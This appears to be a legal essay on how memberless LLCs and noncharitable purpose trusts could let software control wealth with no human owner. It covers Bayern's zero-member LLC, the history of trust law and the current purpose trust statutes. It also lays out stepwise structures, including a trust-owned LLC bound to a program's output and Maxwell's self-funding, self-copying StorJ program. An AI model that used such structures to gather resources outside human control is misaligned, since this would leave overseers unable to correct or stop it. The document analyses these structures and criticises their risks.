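# Companies without members and trusts without beneficiaries as holders of AI-controlled wealth

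## How property can be held with no human owner

An ownerless vehicle is a company or trust whose property no human owns or has a beneficial claim to. Charities are a familiar example, since nobody owns a charitable hospital or collects its surplus. Since 2014, a small group of legal scholars has argued about ownerless vehicles in which software makes the decisions. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, started the argument with a close reading of American statutes on the limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC is a business entity that runs mainly on a private agreement and whose owners are not liable for its debts. Bayern argues that the statutes already let an LLC continue after its last owner has left, with a program deciding what it does. If he is right, an AI system could control wealth without any legislature having granted AI any rights.

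*Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) gives the example of a network of vending machines run by software. The software hires people to install or restock the machines and pays them after verifying that they have done the job. Suppose that a company owns such a network, the servers that run the software, and a bank account. The software controls the company, the founder has left, and no one has a right to the profits. Who owns the money in the account? Who can stop the software? Must the company ever spend any of the money?

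The company owns the money for as long as the law treats it as a company. Whether anyone can stop the program or force the company to give up the money is a much harder question, and the answer depends a good deal on which legal form the founder chose.

Bayern's essay discussed Bitcoin because the currency let software receive and send value without a bank account in somebody's name. An LLC makes Bitcoin unnecessary for this purpose, since a bank can open an account for the LLC itself. Bayern credits the older idea of a company that owns itself to the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a corporation becoming "ownerless" by buying back all of its own shares.

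### Legal personhood in the thin sense

A company can have a bank account because it is a legal person, meaning that the law allows it to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans are natural persons, and all other legal persons are juridical persons. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) counts corporations, governmental bodies, temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador as juridical persons.

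In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern uses a "thin conception" of personhood, meaning only the capacity to perform basic legal functions. These include owning property, making contracts, suing, acting as someone's agent, joining a partnership and holding shares. His more formal version defines a legal person as anything to which the law can attach a right, duty, power or other legal relation in the scheme of Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century theorist.

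Bayern treats disputes over whether companies can claim religious or political freedoms as questions of constitutional or statutory interpretation that have nothing to do with whether an entity can own property. Americans have argued fiercely over such claims, and he points to *Hobby Lobby*, a 2014 Supreme Court case about a religious objection by a family-owned chain of craft stores.

Legal personhood is also separate from moral status. Chesterman distinguishes an instrumental reason for granting personhood, to make it easier to do business and assign responsibility, from an inherent reason, the entity's moral worth. Only the instrumental reason applies to a shell company. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that people who want a fictional legal person for an AI system need only a reasonable act of incorporation setting out its rights and duties, not a theory of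 what robots are. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that can differ between kinds of entity.

In the vending-machine case, the legal person is the company, not the program. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, which governs LLCs in a popular state for forming companies, defines "person" with a long list that includes humans, partnerships, trusts, estates and governments, but not software. Since the owners and managers of an LLC must each be a "person", a program can probably be neither. Its influence has to come through a company whose governing contract commits the company to act on the program's output.

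Chesterman doubts that the analogy with corporations holds for AI, because a corporation's decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders. A corporate shell around an AI system could also let its builders hide behind it. He concludes that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and, for now, none should. The thin sense avoids part of this objection because it requires no new kind of legal person. The worry about hiding remains, and a founder who has left entirely is harder to find than one who has only stepped back. Bayern noted in 2014 that an LLC doesn't exempt its designer from liability for their own negligence. This partly answers the worry, but only while the designer is alive, traceable and able to pay.

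### The LLC, the trust and the charity

An LLC begins to exist when someone files a certificate of formation with the state, and the Delaware Code then treats it as a separate legal entity. The certificate needs little more than the company's name and the details of a registered agent, who accepts lawsuits on its behalf. It need not name the owners, so it would not reveal that the company no longer had any.

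Those owners are the members. A member owns only a share of the company's profits and losses and a right to receive distributions, the payments a company makes to its owners. The Delaware Code gives a member no interest in specific company property, and the New York State Senate's *Nature of membership interest*, a section of that state's LLC law, has the same rule in almost the same words. A member therefore cannot take one of the servers. In Delaware, a member's personal creditors cannot seize one either; they can only collect payments that the company would otherwise have made to the member.

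Unless the members agree otherwise, they run the company themselves, and those entitled to more than half of the profits make the decisions. The Delaware Code also lets them have a manager run it. A member or manager can delegate those powers to someone else, and can make the delegation irrevocable by stating that it is.

An LLC's operating agreement is the private contract that sets how the company is run and who or what makes its decisions. In Delaware, the agreement can be written, oral or implied, and a sole member can make one alone. It binds the company whether or not the company signs it. The Delaware Code's stated policy is to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract. Bayern's technique depends on that freedom, because the founder writes the program's authority into the agreement and then leaves the company.

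A founder who wanted to leave the LLC but keep its wealth under the program's direction would have to draft the LLC agreement around two rules in the Delaware Code. A member may resign only as the agreement allows, and a member who resigns can claim the fair value of his or her interest within a reasonable time unless the agreement provides otherwise. Delaware also defines an LLC as a company "having 1 or more members", and Bayern's main critic has challenged him most strongly on whether an LLC can outlast its last member.

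A trust divides the rights in property between people and needs no company. The settlor, who starts with the property, transfers it to a trustee, who holds legal title and manages it on the settlor's terms for the benefit of the beneficiaries. The beneficiaries can go to court if the trustee fails them. Robert Sitkoff's *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* describes this arrangement in economic terms. The trustee has managerial authority, while the beneficiaries have the residual claim, which is the right to whatever is left over. The trustee may therefore serve the beneficiaries badly, as a manager may serve shareholders badly. The trustee may also depart from the wishes of the settlor, who may have died by then.

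Some trusts have a purpose instead of beneficiaries. The trustee of a noncharitable purpose trust holds property to carry out that purpose, and a person is appointed as enforcer to hold the trustee to it, since no beneficiary can. Delaware's statute allowing perpetual trusts of this kind dates to 2008, according to *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026). A program could not be the trustee, since only a legal person can hold title, but the settlor's terms could require a human or corporate trustee to follow a program's instructions.

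"Charity" is more a legal status than a legal form, and either a nonprofit corporation or a trust can be one. A charity has no owners. It may make a profit, and many do, but the law forbids it to distribute that profit to the people who control it. It must serve a public purpose, and in return it is exempt from income tax. A public enforcer, usually the state attorney general, can sue when its managers misuse the money. A private foundation, which is a charity typically funded by one donor or family, generally has to spend about 5 percent of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year, a requirement called the payout rule.

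### Owning, controlling and benefiting

Someone who owns a house outright holds the title, decides what happens to the house and keeps any rent. Because one person usually does all three, people tend to use "owner" for someone who does any of them. Here, owning an asset means holding legal title to it, controlling it means deciding what happens to it, and benefiting from it means having a claim to what it yields.

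| Vehicle | Who owns the assets | Who controls them | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLC | The company | The members, or a manager they have agreed on | The members, through distributions |
| Family trust | The trustee, who holds legal title | The trustee, within the settlor's terms | The named beneficiaries |
| Charity | The charity, or its trustees | Its board or trustees | The public, with no individual claim to the surplus |
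| Zero-member LLC | The company, if the law lets it continue | Whatever the operating agreement designates, possibly a program | Nobody has a claim |
| Noncharitable purpose trust | The trustee, who holds legal title | The trustee, with an enforcer watching | Nobody has a claim; the property serves the purpose |

A zero-member LLC (one that continues to exist after its last member has left) holds title to its servers just as an ordinary LLC does. It no longer has members who could claim the profits and who would ordinarily be able to rewrite the operating agreement or replace whoever runs the business. Bayern accepts that such an LLC would still face ordinary regulation, and that the state or another eligible party might sue to dissolve it.

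Businesses already separate control from benefit on a large scale. At Patagonia, the American clothing company, a perpetual purpose trust manages the company while a tax-exempt nonprofit holds the rights to the cash and spends it on environmental causes. Eldar and Ørberg attribute the split to tax: because the nonprofit does not manage the business, its income from the business counts as passive and goes untaxed. In Europe, charitable foundations control Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex. Large businesses can therefore work without human owners in charge. Humans still sit on the boards of these foundations and act as trustees, but a zero-member LLC directed by a program would remove them from control as well.

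### Why accumulation matters

Company members and trust beneficiaries tend to ask for money they are owed. Once a distribution falls due under a Delaware operating agreement, a member has all the remedies of a creditor against the company. A trust beneficiary can sue a trustee who wrongly withholds a payment.

There is decent evidence that this kind of pressure leads ordinary companies to pay out cash. *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2000) tests two explanations of dividends. In the first, minority shareholders force insiders to give up cash, so dividends should be higher where the law protects those shareholders better. In the second, insiders pay dividends to earn a good name before they next sell shares, so dividends should be lower where legal protection already reassures investors. The 1998 working paper compared some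 4,000 companies in 33 countries, and the results favoured the first explanation.

An ownerless vehicle has no equivalent of those shareholders. The closest thing economists have studied is the nonprofit, which also has no residual claimants. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, describe a nonprofit's reserves as both a buffer and a temptation. A soup kitchen needs savings because a recession brings both more hungry people and fewer donations. But a manager with a large fund can spend it on pet projects or a higher salary. In their most striking case, the five trustees of the Bishop Estate, a Hawaiian charitable trust with an endowment worth $10 billion in 1997, diverted money to political donations and to companies they owned.

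Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, looked for the same problem across a broad sample of American nonprofits from 1992 to 2001. They used a statistical model to predict how large an endowment each organization needed and counted anything above that as excess. Most of the excess persisted for years. Organizations with excess endowments did not expand their programs faster, spent a smaller share of their budgets on charitable work, and paid their chief executives more.

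The second half of that finding is shaky. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"*, reproduced the link with higher pay, but when they changed the model to fit the theory better, excess endowments were associated with falling pay and more spending on programs. For a company run by software, the dispute over salaries probably matters less than the fact that no one can demand the money. Core and colleagues point out that nonprofits have no equivalent of dividends or share buybacks, and no feasible way to return spare cash to donors. The same would be true of an LLC with no members, unless its agreement named someone to pay.

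The difference becomes large over time. A $10 million fund that earns 5 percent a year after tax and costs, and pays nothing out, holds about $1.3 billion after a century. A private foundation that earned the same return but spent 5 percent of its assets every year would not grow.

A program need not accumulate wealth. Bayern guessed in 2014 that an ownerless vending network might charge less than its rivals because it had no need to make a profit, and he compared it to a conventional nonprofit that requires little oversight. That might happen if the founder wrote the program's instructions to keep prices low. But the comparison is generous, because large donors often sit on a nonprofit's board and the attorney general can sue over misuse of its funds. An LLC with no members need not have donors or a board, and LLC law does not require it to have a charitable purpose that an official could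 enforce.

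## Trusts for purposes, from prohibition to statute, 1799 to 2026

Long before anyone proposed a company without members, people tried to leave property in trust for a purpose instead of a person. English and American judges usually refused to enforce such trusts because they worried that nobody could hold the trustee to the purpose, and that property would stay tied up, or keep growing, long after its owner had died. Since 1989, legislatures have removed most of these obstacles in the places where wealthy people like to set up trusts. A founder can now make the trustee of a purpose trust the only member of an LLC, which avoids the argument over whether an LLC can exist without a member.

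### The beneficiary principle

Ann Cracherode left the rest of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he approved of. The bishop was willing, but her next of kin claimed the money and won *Morice v Bishop of Durham* in 1804 and again on appeal in 1805. Sir William Grant, the judge in 1804, reasoned that a trustee whom no court could control would really be an owner. A trust for anything other than charity therefore needed a definite object: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." Lawyers call this the beneficiary principle.

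Charities escaped the prohibition because a public official could enforce them. In *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*, Gary (2025), a law professor who helped draft the Oregon statute, traces the exception to charities' public benefit, which justifies legal intervention. But a kind purpose is not always legally charitable. Gary gives the example of a fund to give schoolchildren a little money for sweets on the last day of term. A court found that purpose benevolent but not charitable, and the trust failed.

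English judges still applied the principle strictly in the 1950s. In *Re Astor* (1952), the trustees held a fund for "the maintenance of good relations between nations" and the independence of newspapers. The court declared the trust void because nobody could enforce it, according to ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, a tax planners' account of the doctrine. Albert Endacott left his money to a Devon parish council to provide "some useful memorial to myself". In *Re Endacott* (1959), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce that gift too, and limited the exceptions to a few old ones: monuments and graves, animals, and probably religious rites.

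American courts were a little more accommodating. Some let a willing trustee carry out a noncharitable purpose as an "honorary trust", though nobody could compel the trustee to do so. If the trustee did nothing within a reasonable time, the settlor's heirs could recover the property in court. Judges also rejected purposes they thought capricious, and Gary's examples include orders to destroy a house and to publish worthless writings. An honorary trust would be a poor way to hold a fortune directed by a program, because the trustee could choose to stop following the program's directions.

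### Limits on time and accumulation

The separate rule against perpetuities limits how long ownership can remain unsettled. In its traditional form, it makes an interest in property void unless the interest is certain to vest or fail within 21 years after the death of somebody alive when the settlor created it. An interest vests when it belongs to an identified person with no condition left to satisfy. A trust may therefore outlast the period if all of its interests vest in time.

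Judges applied the same period as the maximum duration of purpose trusts. If there was no human life to measure it by, the limit was 21 years. Gary notes that an animal cannot serve as a measuring life because it is not a legal person, and by that reasoning a program could not either.

The rule against accumulations limits how long trustees may add income to the capital instead of paying it to someone. Its best-known source is the will of Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797. He left most of his fortune, some £600,000 or more, to trustees who were to reinvest the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died, and then divide the fund among certain male descendants. His family challenged the will, but the Lord Chancellor upheld it in *Thellusson v Woodford* in 1799, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. The will complied with the rule against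 perpetuities because the waiting period was measured entirely by lives in being.

The last of those lives ended in 1856. At a steady 5 percent return, the fund would have grown nearly eighteenfold by then. Some contemporaries feared a private fortune large enough to endanger the country, and Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in 1800, before the appeal was over. The Act limited accumulation to one of a few periods, such as the settlor's life or the 21 years after his death. *Brown v. Williamson's Executors*, a nineteenth-century Pennsylvania decision, noted that if a settlor in England asked for longer, only the excess was void. Lawsuits and bad management consumed so much of Thellusson's fund that his heirs received an unremarkable sum.

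Thellusson's trust alarmed Parliament because of the fund's growth. It did not lack an enforcer, since it had beneficiaries who could and did sue.

Pennsylvania adopted similar limits. In *Hillyard v. Miller* (1849), Chief Justice Gibson of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania wrote that the rule against perpetuities restricts accumulation trusts as strictly as it does legal estates. He quoted a seventeenth-century English judge who thought perpetual family trusts would be "destructive of the commonwealth". An 1853 statute then generally capped accumulations at 21 years, according to a lower court opinion quoted in *In re Estate of Edwards*.

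Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, tested how far a charitable purpose would stretch these limits. He believed that governments should live on the income of enormous endowments instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he put fairly modest sums into five trusts for the benefit of Pennsylvania, which were to last from 500 to 1,000 years. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Trust of Holdeen* (1979) describes the terms of one. Each year the trustees were to pay the Unitarian Universalist Association, a religious body, one five-hundredth of the income for each year since July 1944. They would reinvest the rest until 2444, when the state would receive everything. The association's share was 2 percent of the income after ten years and 50 percent after 250. Even with those payments, a dollar earning 4 percent a year would have become about $19,000 by 2444.

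Pennsylvania's orphans' court, which handles trusts, struck down the instructions to accumulate, and the state's highest court affirmed. Both courts relied on *James Estate*, a 1964 case in which a man had ordered a charitable trust to accumulate income for 400 years. Charitable trusts may accumulate income only as far as is reasonable given their purposes and circumstances. The 400-year accumulation had failed that test, so accumulations of 500 and 1,000 years plainly failed it too.

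By one estimate the trusts already held more than $12 million, and the main dispute was over the income that the trustees had unlawfully accumulated. The judges ruled that the instructions were void from the start, because a 500-year accumulation is unreasonable on the day the settlor orders it and a delay in bringing the matter to court does not make it lawful. They rejected Pennsylvania's argument that the instructions became void only when a judge said so, which would have preserved the state's claim to the income that had built up before then. The income went to the association under a fallback clause that Holdeen had written for any income he could not lawfully accumulate.

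Two details matter for ownerless wealth. The trusts survived because nobody had challenged their length, and they only had to start paying out. The trustees asked the court whether the instructions were valid, years after the accumulation had begun. If they had simply kept reinvesting, someone else would have had to sue, and Pennsylvania had no obvious reason to because it was the intended recipient of the whole fund.

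American legislatures have since loosened both rules, especially the perpetuities rule. Some states have abolished it, some let a settlor opt out, and others, such as Nevada (365 years) and Wyoming (1,000 years), have lengthened the period to centuries. More than half of the states have loosened the rule in one of these ways. Financial Advisor's *The South Dakota Story* dates that state's repeal to 1983 and credits it with making possible "dynasty trusts", which hold a family's money for generations without estate tax. Other states have adopted a milder reform that gives an interest a flat 90 years to vest.

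Repealing the perpetuities rule doesn't necessarily repeal the limit on accumulation. Sneddon's *The Sleeper Has Awakened* argued that the forgotten rule against accumulations could derail the trend toward perpetual trusts by stopping them from retaining income. South Dakota Codified Laws' *Trusts for noncharitable purposes* expressly provides that the state has no perpetuities rule, no restriction on accumulating income and no common law limit on the duration of purpose trusts. If Holdeen's fund were recast as a noncharitable trust in South Dakota, it would not face the objection that defeated it in Philadelphia.

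### The statutes that opened the door

Bermuda passed a law allowing purpose trusts in 1989, and the Cayman Islands did so in 1997. In the United States, the main model was the Uniform Trust Code of 2000, a draft statute that states may adopt and alter. *Practicing with a purpose (trust)* (Legal News, 2018), by the Boston lawyers Alexander Bove and Melissa Langa, counted more than 30 states that recognized purpose trusts through the code or a variation on it.

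| Law | Permitted purposes | Longest duration | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | Any lawful purpose that is certain enough to carry out and not against public policy | No limit | Settlor, trustee or anyone with a sufficient interest; Attorney General as a last resort |
| Cayman STAR trust | Lawful purposes, people or both, if not against public policy | No limit | Enforcer, who is compulsory |
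| Uniform Trust Code, section 408 | Care of an animal alive during the settlor's lifetime | Death of the last animal | Person named in the trust, or one the court appoints |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | Any valid noncharitable purpose | 21 years, unless the state chooses another figure | Person named in the trust, or one the court appoints |
| Delaware | Any declared purpose "not impossible of attainment" | No limit | Enforcer named in the trust, or one the Court of Chancery appoints |
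| South Dakota | Any lawful noncharitable purpose, including the upkeep of property | No limit | Enforcer named in the trust; otherwise the court must appoint one |
| Oregon stewardship trust | A business purpose | No limit, if the trust's terms provide for that | One or more enforcers, alongside a committee of at least three |

The drafters of the Uniform Trust Code had modest purposes in mind. Gary traces their examples to the old honorary trusts for a dog, a grave or masses for the dead. Section 409 nevertheless allows a trust for any valid purpose, and its main restriction is a 21-year limit on duration. Vermont, Oregon and Wyoming each have a statute titled *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*. Vermont's keeps the 21-year limit, Oregon's allows 90 years, and Wyoming's provides that no common law limit applies to the duration of purpose trusts.

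The end date matters because it limits how long the property can go without an owner. Under Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, a trust that still exists after 21 years ends, and the remaining property goes where the trust document directs. If the document gives no direction, the property goes to the settlor, if alive, or otherwise to whoever is entitled to it under rules tied to the settlor's estate. Section 409 also lets a court release money that the purpose doesn't need, a power that worries business owners and that Delaware left out.

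Gary notes that a Delaware trust has 110 years to dispose of real property it holds directly, but that shares in a company owning the same property are exempt. A trust could therefore keep a data centre forever by holding it through a company.

Cayman's Special Trusts Alternative Regime (STAR) separates benefit from enforcement more completely than any of the American regimes. A STAR trust may have human beneficiaries, but they cannot ordinarily enforce it or even inspect its records, according to the law firm Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR trusts* (2025). Another firm's note, Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024), identifies section 100 of the Trusts Act as the provision that gives standing to the enforcers alone. In exchange, the trustee must be, or include, a licensed trust company, so every STAR trust has at least one regulated trustee.

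In Cayman, unlimited duration was once available only to STAR trusts and charities. *Into perpetuity* (2026), by the law firm Harneys, reports that discretionary trusts there were limited to 150 years until August 2024. In March 2026 Harneys obtained what it believes was the first court order under the new regime to free an existing family trust from its fixed term.

Oregon's stewardship trust, created in 2019, is the most demanding form in the table. Oregon Revised Statutes' *Stewardship trust* requires a committee of at least three "persons", each with a duty of loyalty to the trust's purpose. The committee normally votes the trust's shares and may replace the trustee. The trustee must follow the committee's directions unless they plainly contradict the trust's terms or would be a serious breach of duty. Nobody may hold more than one of the roles of trustee, enforcer and committee member.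 A program could fill none of these roles, and a settlor who wanted to involve as few people as possible would choose another form.

### Appointing an enforcer, and doing without one

The statutes meet Sir William Grant's objection by providing for an enforcer, a person in whose favour a court can decree performance but who receives none of the property. The settlor normally names the enforcer in the trust document and sets out how to choose a successor. The enforcer can demand information and take the trustee to court.

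Bove and Langa thought South Dakota's original version of the enforcer was weak, "treated more like a bat boy than an umpire". Under the law as it stood in 2018, a trust "may" have an enforcer, and a court "may" appoint one if it did not. The trustee could also remove an enforcer for hostility. The legislature amended the law in 2020. Under the present text of South Dakota Codified Laws' *Enforcement of purpose of trust by enforcer*, the court "shall" appoint an enforcer if none is acting, and an enforcer cannot also be the trustee. A trustee must now petition a court to remove an enforcer. South Dakota Codified Laws' *Removal of enforcer* (2026) still lists hostility as a ground, but only if it is significant and unjustified.

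That is an improvement, but somebody must still tell the court that the post is empty. South Dakota Codified Laws' *Filings, reports, accounting, separation of funds, appointment, and registration of purpose trust* (2026) requires routine reports only if an enforcer, a court or the trust document calls for them. If the enforcer died and the trustee didn't report it, a court might not learn of the vacancy for a long time.

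Delaware gives settlors even more freedom. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, approved in August 2025, applies even to older trusts. As amended, the Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery, the state's business and trusts court, appoint an enforcer when none is left. Someone with more than a general public interest in the purpose may ask it to do so, unless the trust document provides otherwise. The document may also give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust, and may relieve the enforcer of the fiduciary duty to put the trust's purpose ahead of their own interests. A settlor could therefore choose one friendly enforcer and shut out nearly everyone else. The statute doesn't specify who should ask for a replacement if that person dies and the document has excluded other petitioners. The trustee presumably could, but has the least reason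 to want a new enforcer.

Bermuda, by contrast, abolished the compulsory enforcer in a 2009 amendment, and anyone whom the court considers to have a sufficient interest may now apply to it, according to the law firm Carey Olsen (2022). *Purpose trusts*, by the law firm Appleby, adds that the final power rests with the Attorney General.

### What purpose trusts hold in practice

Most of the prominent American examples control a company. Organically Grown Company, an Oregon distributor of organic produce, moved to trust ownership in April 2018. Its founders wanted to retire without selling to a buyer who might abandon their environmental mission. Oregon had no suitable statute yet, so they set up a Delaware trust with a bank's trust company as trustee. A loan financed the initial purchase of half the voting shares, which gave the trust control, and the company then used its earnings to buy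 back more. Outside investors hold non-voting preferred shares with a 5 percent base dividend. Farmers, employees, customers, investors and community allies elect the committee that steers the trust.

Patagonia's owners followed in 2022. Their purpose trust holds all the voting shares, about 2 percent of the stock, and a nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective, holds the rest. The boat builder Grady-White has since copied the design. The American Heart Association's *Purpose Trusts*, an article for estate planners, reports that Grady-White's purpose trust will hold the voting shares in perpetuity while a nonprofit receives and distributes the profits.

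Anthropic, an AI developer, uses a purpose trust to choose directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who had helped design the trust, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in October 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that carry very limited rights to money but let the trustees elect one, then two and finally three of the company's five directors. Its purpose mirrors the company's stated mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The design called for five human trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A separate Delaware trust institution handles a few administrative tasks.

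Anthropic's trust relies on the Delaware statute for enforcement. The company may enforce the trust, and so may groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can also amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, a power that Morley and his co-authors call "a kind of failsafe".

We can learn more from these examples about control than about ownerless wealth. At Patagonia and Grady-White a nonprofit receives the profits, and at Anthropic the financial rights belong almost entirely to ordinary investors. Organically Grown has outside shareholders who expect a dividend. In each case the trust holds votes, while someone else has a claim to money and a reason to keep watch.

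### Software behind the trustee

A program can have more or less influence over a human trustee without being a trustee itself. The trustee might consult it and remain free to ignore its output, or the trust's terms might make that output binding.

Murphy (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, proposes training a program on the settlor's emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. Murphy, a trusts lawyer, and his colleague David Hirsch want it to answer questions about the settlor's wishes that courts now have to guess at. For example, when Beryl Buck's bequest to the needy of one California county rose sharply in value, nobody could ask her whether she would have wanted to help other counties too. Murphy accepts that present law doesn't seem to allow a program to be a trustee, so he suggests appointing an LLC whose operating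 agreement requires its human manager to follow the program.

Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against the program's errors, but this conflicts with the manager's duty to obey the program. The manager can be a safeguard only if free to refuse a bad instruction, and that freedom would give the manager the final say. Without it, a sensible professional would hesitate to take the job. Trust law also generally requires a minimum of good faith that a settlor cannot waive, so a trustee who knowingly carried out a dishonest instruction could not use the trust's terms as a defence. The program therefore has less control over a trustee than the document suggests.

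A founder could put the software one level lower, inside a company that the trust owns. The steps are not exotic:

1. The founder forms an LLC, moves the money and servers into it, and writes an operating agreement that commits the company to act on the program's output.
2. The founder creates a purpose trust in a state such as Delaware or South Dakota, with the stated purpose of holding the LLC and keeping it running under that agreement.
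3. The founder transfers the whole membership interest to the trustee, names an enforcer, and keeps no right to take anything back.

The LLC now has one member, the trustee, so the arrangement does not depend on Bayern's contested claim about companies with no members. The trustee owns the membership interest, not the servers or the cash, and must use that interest for the trust's purpose. No human has a beneficial claim to any of these assets. If the purpose is to keep the business going, the company can apparently retain its profits without a breach of trust.

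Lawyers already set up companies that nobody owns in the ordinary sense. Gary mentions Jersey's special purpose vehicles, which issue debt securities and whose shares a charitable or noncharitable purpose trust may hold. Collas Crill lists "orphan structuring", the trade's name for such arrangements, among the common uses of STAR trusts. These companies have human directors and usually a narrow purpose, such as holding loans until investors have been repaid. Letting a program direct the business would be new, though a purpose trust could own the shares as it does now.

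South Dakota's wording suits the plan unusually well. South Dakota Codified Laws' *Trust for care of animal, care of other property* validates a trust for the "maintenance, promotion, continuation" or preservation of any property. The copyright in software is property, and so are the machines that run it. A settlor could make the upkeep of the AI system the trust's purpose and give the trust a profitable LLC to pay for it. A court might still object to an enormous fund for such a minor purpose, since the older cases on capricious purposes took account of how much money a settlor had tied up.

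Humans would remain in at least two posts, those of trustee and enforcer. The trustee, or a corporate trustee's staff, would exercise the member's rights, and would also sign the LLC's contracts unless the operating agreement appointed a separate manager. The enforcer would monitor the trustee. Both might be companies, since Gary discusses corporate enforcers and the Delaware statute requires only "a person", but a company also acts through people unless it too defers to software.

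The trustee and the enforcer could undo the founder's plan. As the LLC's only member, the trustee could try to rewrite the operating agreement and switch the program off. The trust's terms could forbid that, but the enforcer would then have to object. If the two agreed, there might be nobody left to complain. Delaware's default procedure for modifying trusts makes this easier, because when a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, it calls for the enforcers' consent instead. The founder can restrict this in the trust document. Even so, a trust-owned LLC seems more likely than a memberless company to exist legally, but less likely to keep the program in charge.

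### Crawford on trusts for AI companions

In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026), Bridget Crawford argues that the beneficiary principle was always a device for enforcement, not a theory of whom trusts ought to serve. It ensured that someone with a legal claim would monitor the trustee. On this view, purpose trusts are a systematic response to real limitations of the old rule, and their success depends on how well they replace that monitoring.

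The older cases mostly support her account of the beneficiary principle. Grant's test in *Morice* was whether someone could obtain a court order. Charities were exempt because an official could obtain one, and modern statutes satisfy the test by providing for an enforcer. But her account doesn't explain the limits on time and accumulation. Thellusson's trust had relatives ready to sue, and Holdeen's had a church and a state. Parliament and the Pennsylvania courts objected to the settlors' instructions themselves, and a diligent enforcer would only have ensured that the trustees followed them and kept accumulating money.

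Crawford treats trusts for AI companions, programs that people use for company and conversation, as the limiting case. She thinks current law most likely permits a trust to maintain such a program perpetually. Like a pet trust, it would depend on an enforcer, because neither a chatbot nor a dog can sue a trustee who neglects it. But a pet trust under section 408 ends when the animal dies, while a program can be moved to new hardware indefinitely. In a state that doesn't limit how long trusts last, the trust could pay for the program's hosting until the money ran out.

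She criticises trust law's shift from protecting beneficiaries to honouring the settlor's wishes because it displaces people who held rights, concentrates discretion in trustees and raises questions about who gets the use of the wealth. She would rename and reclassify purpose trusts, impose stricter duties and more oversight on their trustees, and limit how long the trusts last and how much property they may hold.

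Her time limit would affect the trust-owned LLC most, since it would force the trustee to pass the company to someone after a set number of years. A cap on resources would be harder to apply, because the trust would hold a single asset, the membership interest, which might be worth little when the founder transferred it and a great deal fifty years later. Unless the cap counted growth inside the company, a founder could comply with it on the first day and the program could then accumulate any amount of wealth.

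## The argument for a company with no members, 2013 to 2016

A trust-owned LLC has a trustee and an enforcer who could undo the founder's plan. Bayern's design has neither, because the founder leaves the company and is not replaced. He published it in April 2014, when Bitcoin was new to most lawyers, and proposed the memberless company as a legal entity for programs that could already hold money in practice.

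### Software that holds money

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank or company in charge. A network of computers maintains its ledger. Anyone who has a private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins that the ledger assigns to that key. American banks must verify their customers' identities, but the Bitcoin network checks only the key. A program can store a key, so it can take payments from customers and pay its suppliers.

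Bayern cited *StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011), in which the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell described a program that would sell file storage and pay its own bills. A customer would send enough bitcoin to cover 24 hours of storage and one download. Each further day and each byte transferred would reduce the file's balance, and the program would delete the file if the balance stayed negative too long. The program would rent space from hosting companies that accepted bitcoin, and spend its earnings on starting copies of itself with other hosts.

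Maxwell did not assume much intelligence. The program could not work out how to install itself with an unfamiliar host, so it would buy the instructions from people. Anyone offering instructions would have to put up the whole cost of the new copy. The parent program would test the copy, send it customers and take a share of its profits, and would repay the investor with interest once the copy had proved reliable. A bad proposal would cost the person who made it money, so the program would not have to recognize fraud in order to discourage it. (A later startup, Storj, took its name from the proposal, as Hypepotamus' *Startup Storj Rethinks Object Storage with Their Open Source Network* reports, but it had an ordinary human leadership team.)

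A program can hold the key to some coins, but it cannot legally own them or sue anyone, because it is not a legal person. It would have no legal claim against a thief who copied the key and spent the coins, or against a hosting company that took its payment and shut it down. Maxwell had noticed part of the problem. He suggested that customers and investors could sue over their own losses, and that a copy of the program could order the paperwork for a corporation through web forms. The program's users would technically own that corporation, but its charter would give them little authority over it.

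Bayern's essay went further and described a company with no owners. It also considered what would happen to people harmed by a program with no legal form. A court could hold the designer liable for negligence, if anyone could find the designer, or order someone to break into the program's computer and seize its keys. Bayern thought judges could even let people sue the program directly, though he admitted this would seem strange. If the program operated through a company, its customers and victims could sue the company as they would any other.

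### The four steps

The technique has four steps, as Bayern later restated it, and each depends on a legal proposition:

1. One person, the founder, can form an LLC and be its only member.
2. The founder can adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a program's output directs.
3. The founder can transfer to the company the machines that run the program and the rights in its software.
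4. The founder can withdraw, and the company will continue with no members.

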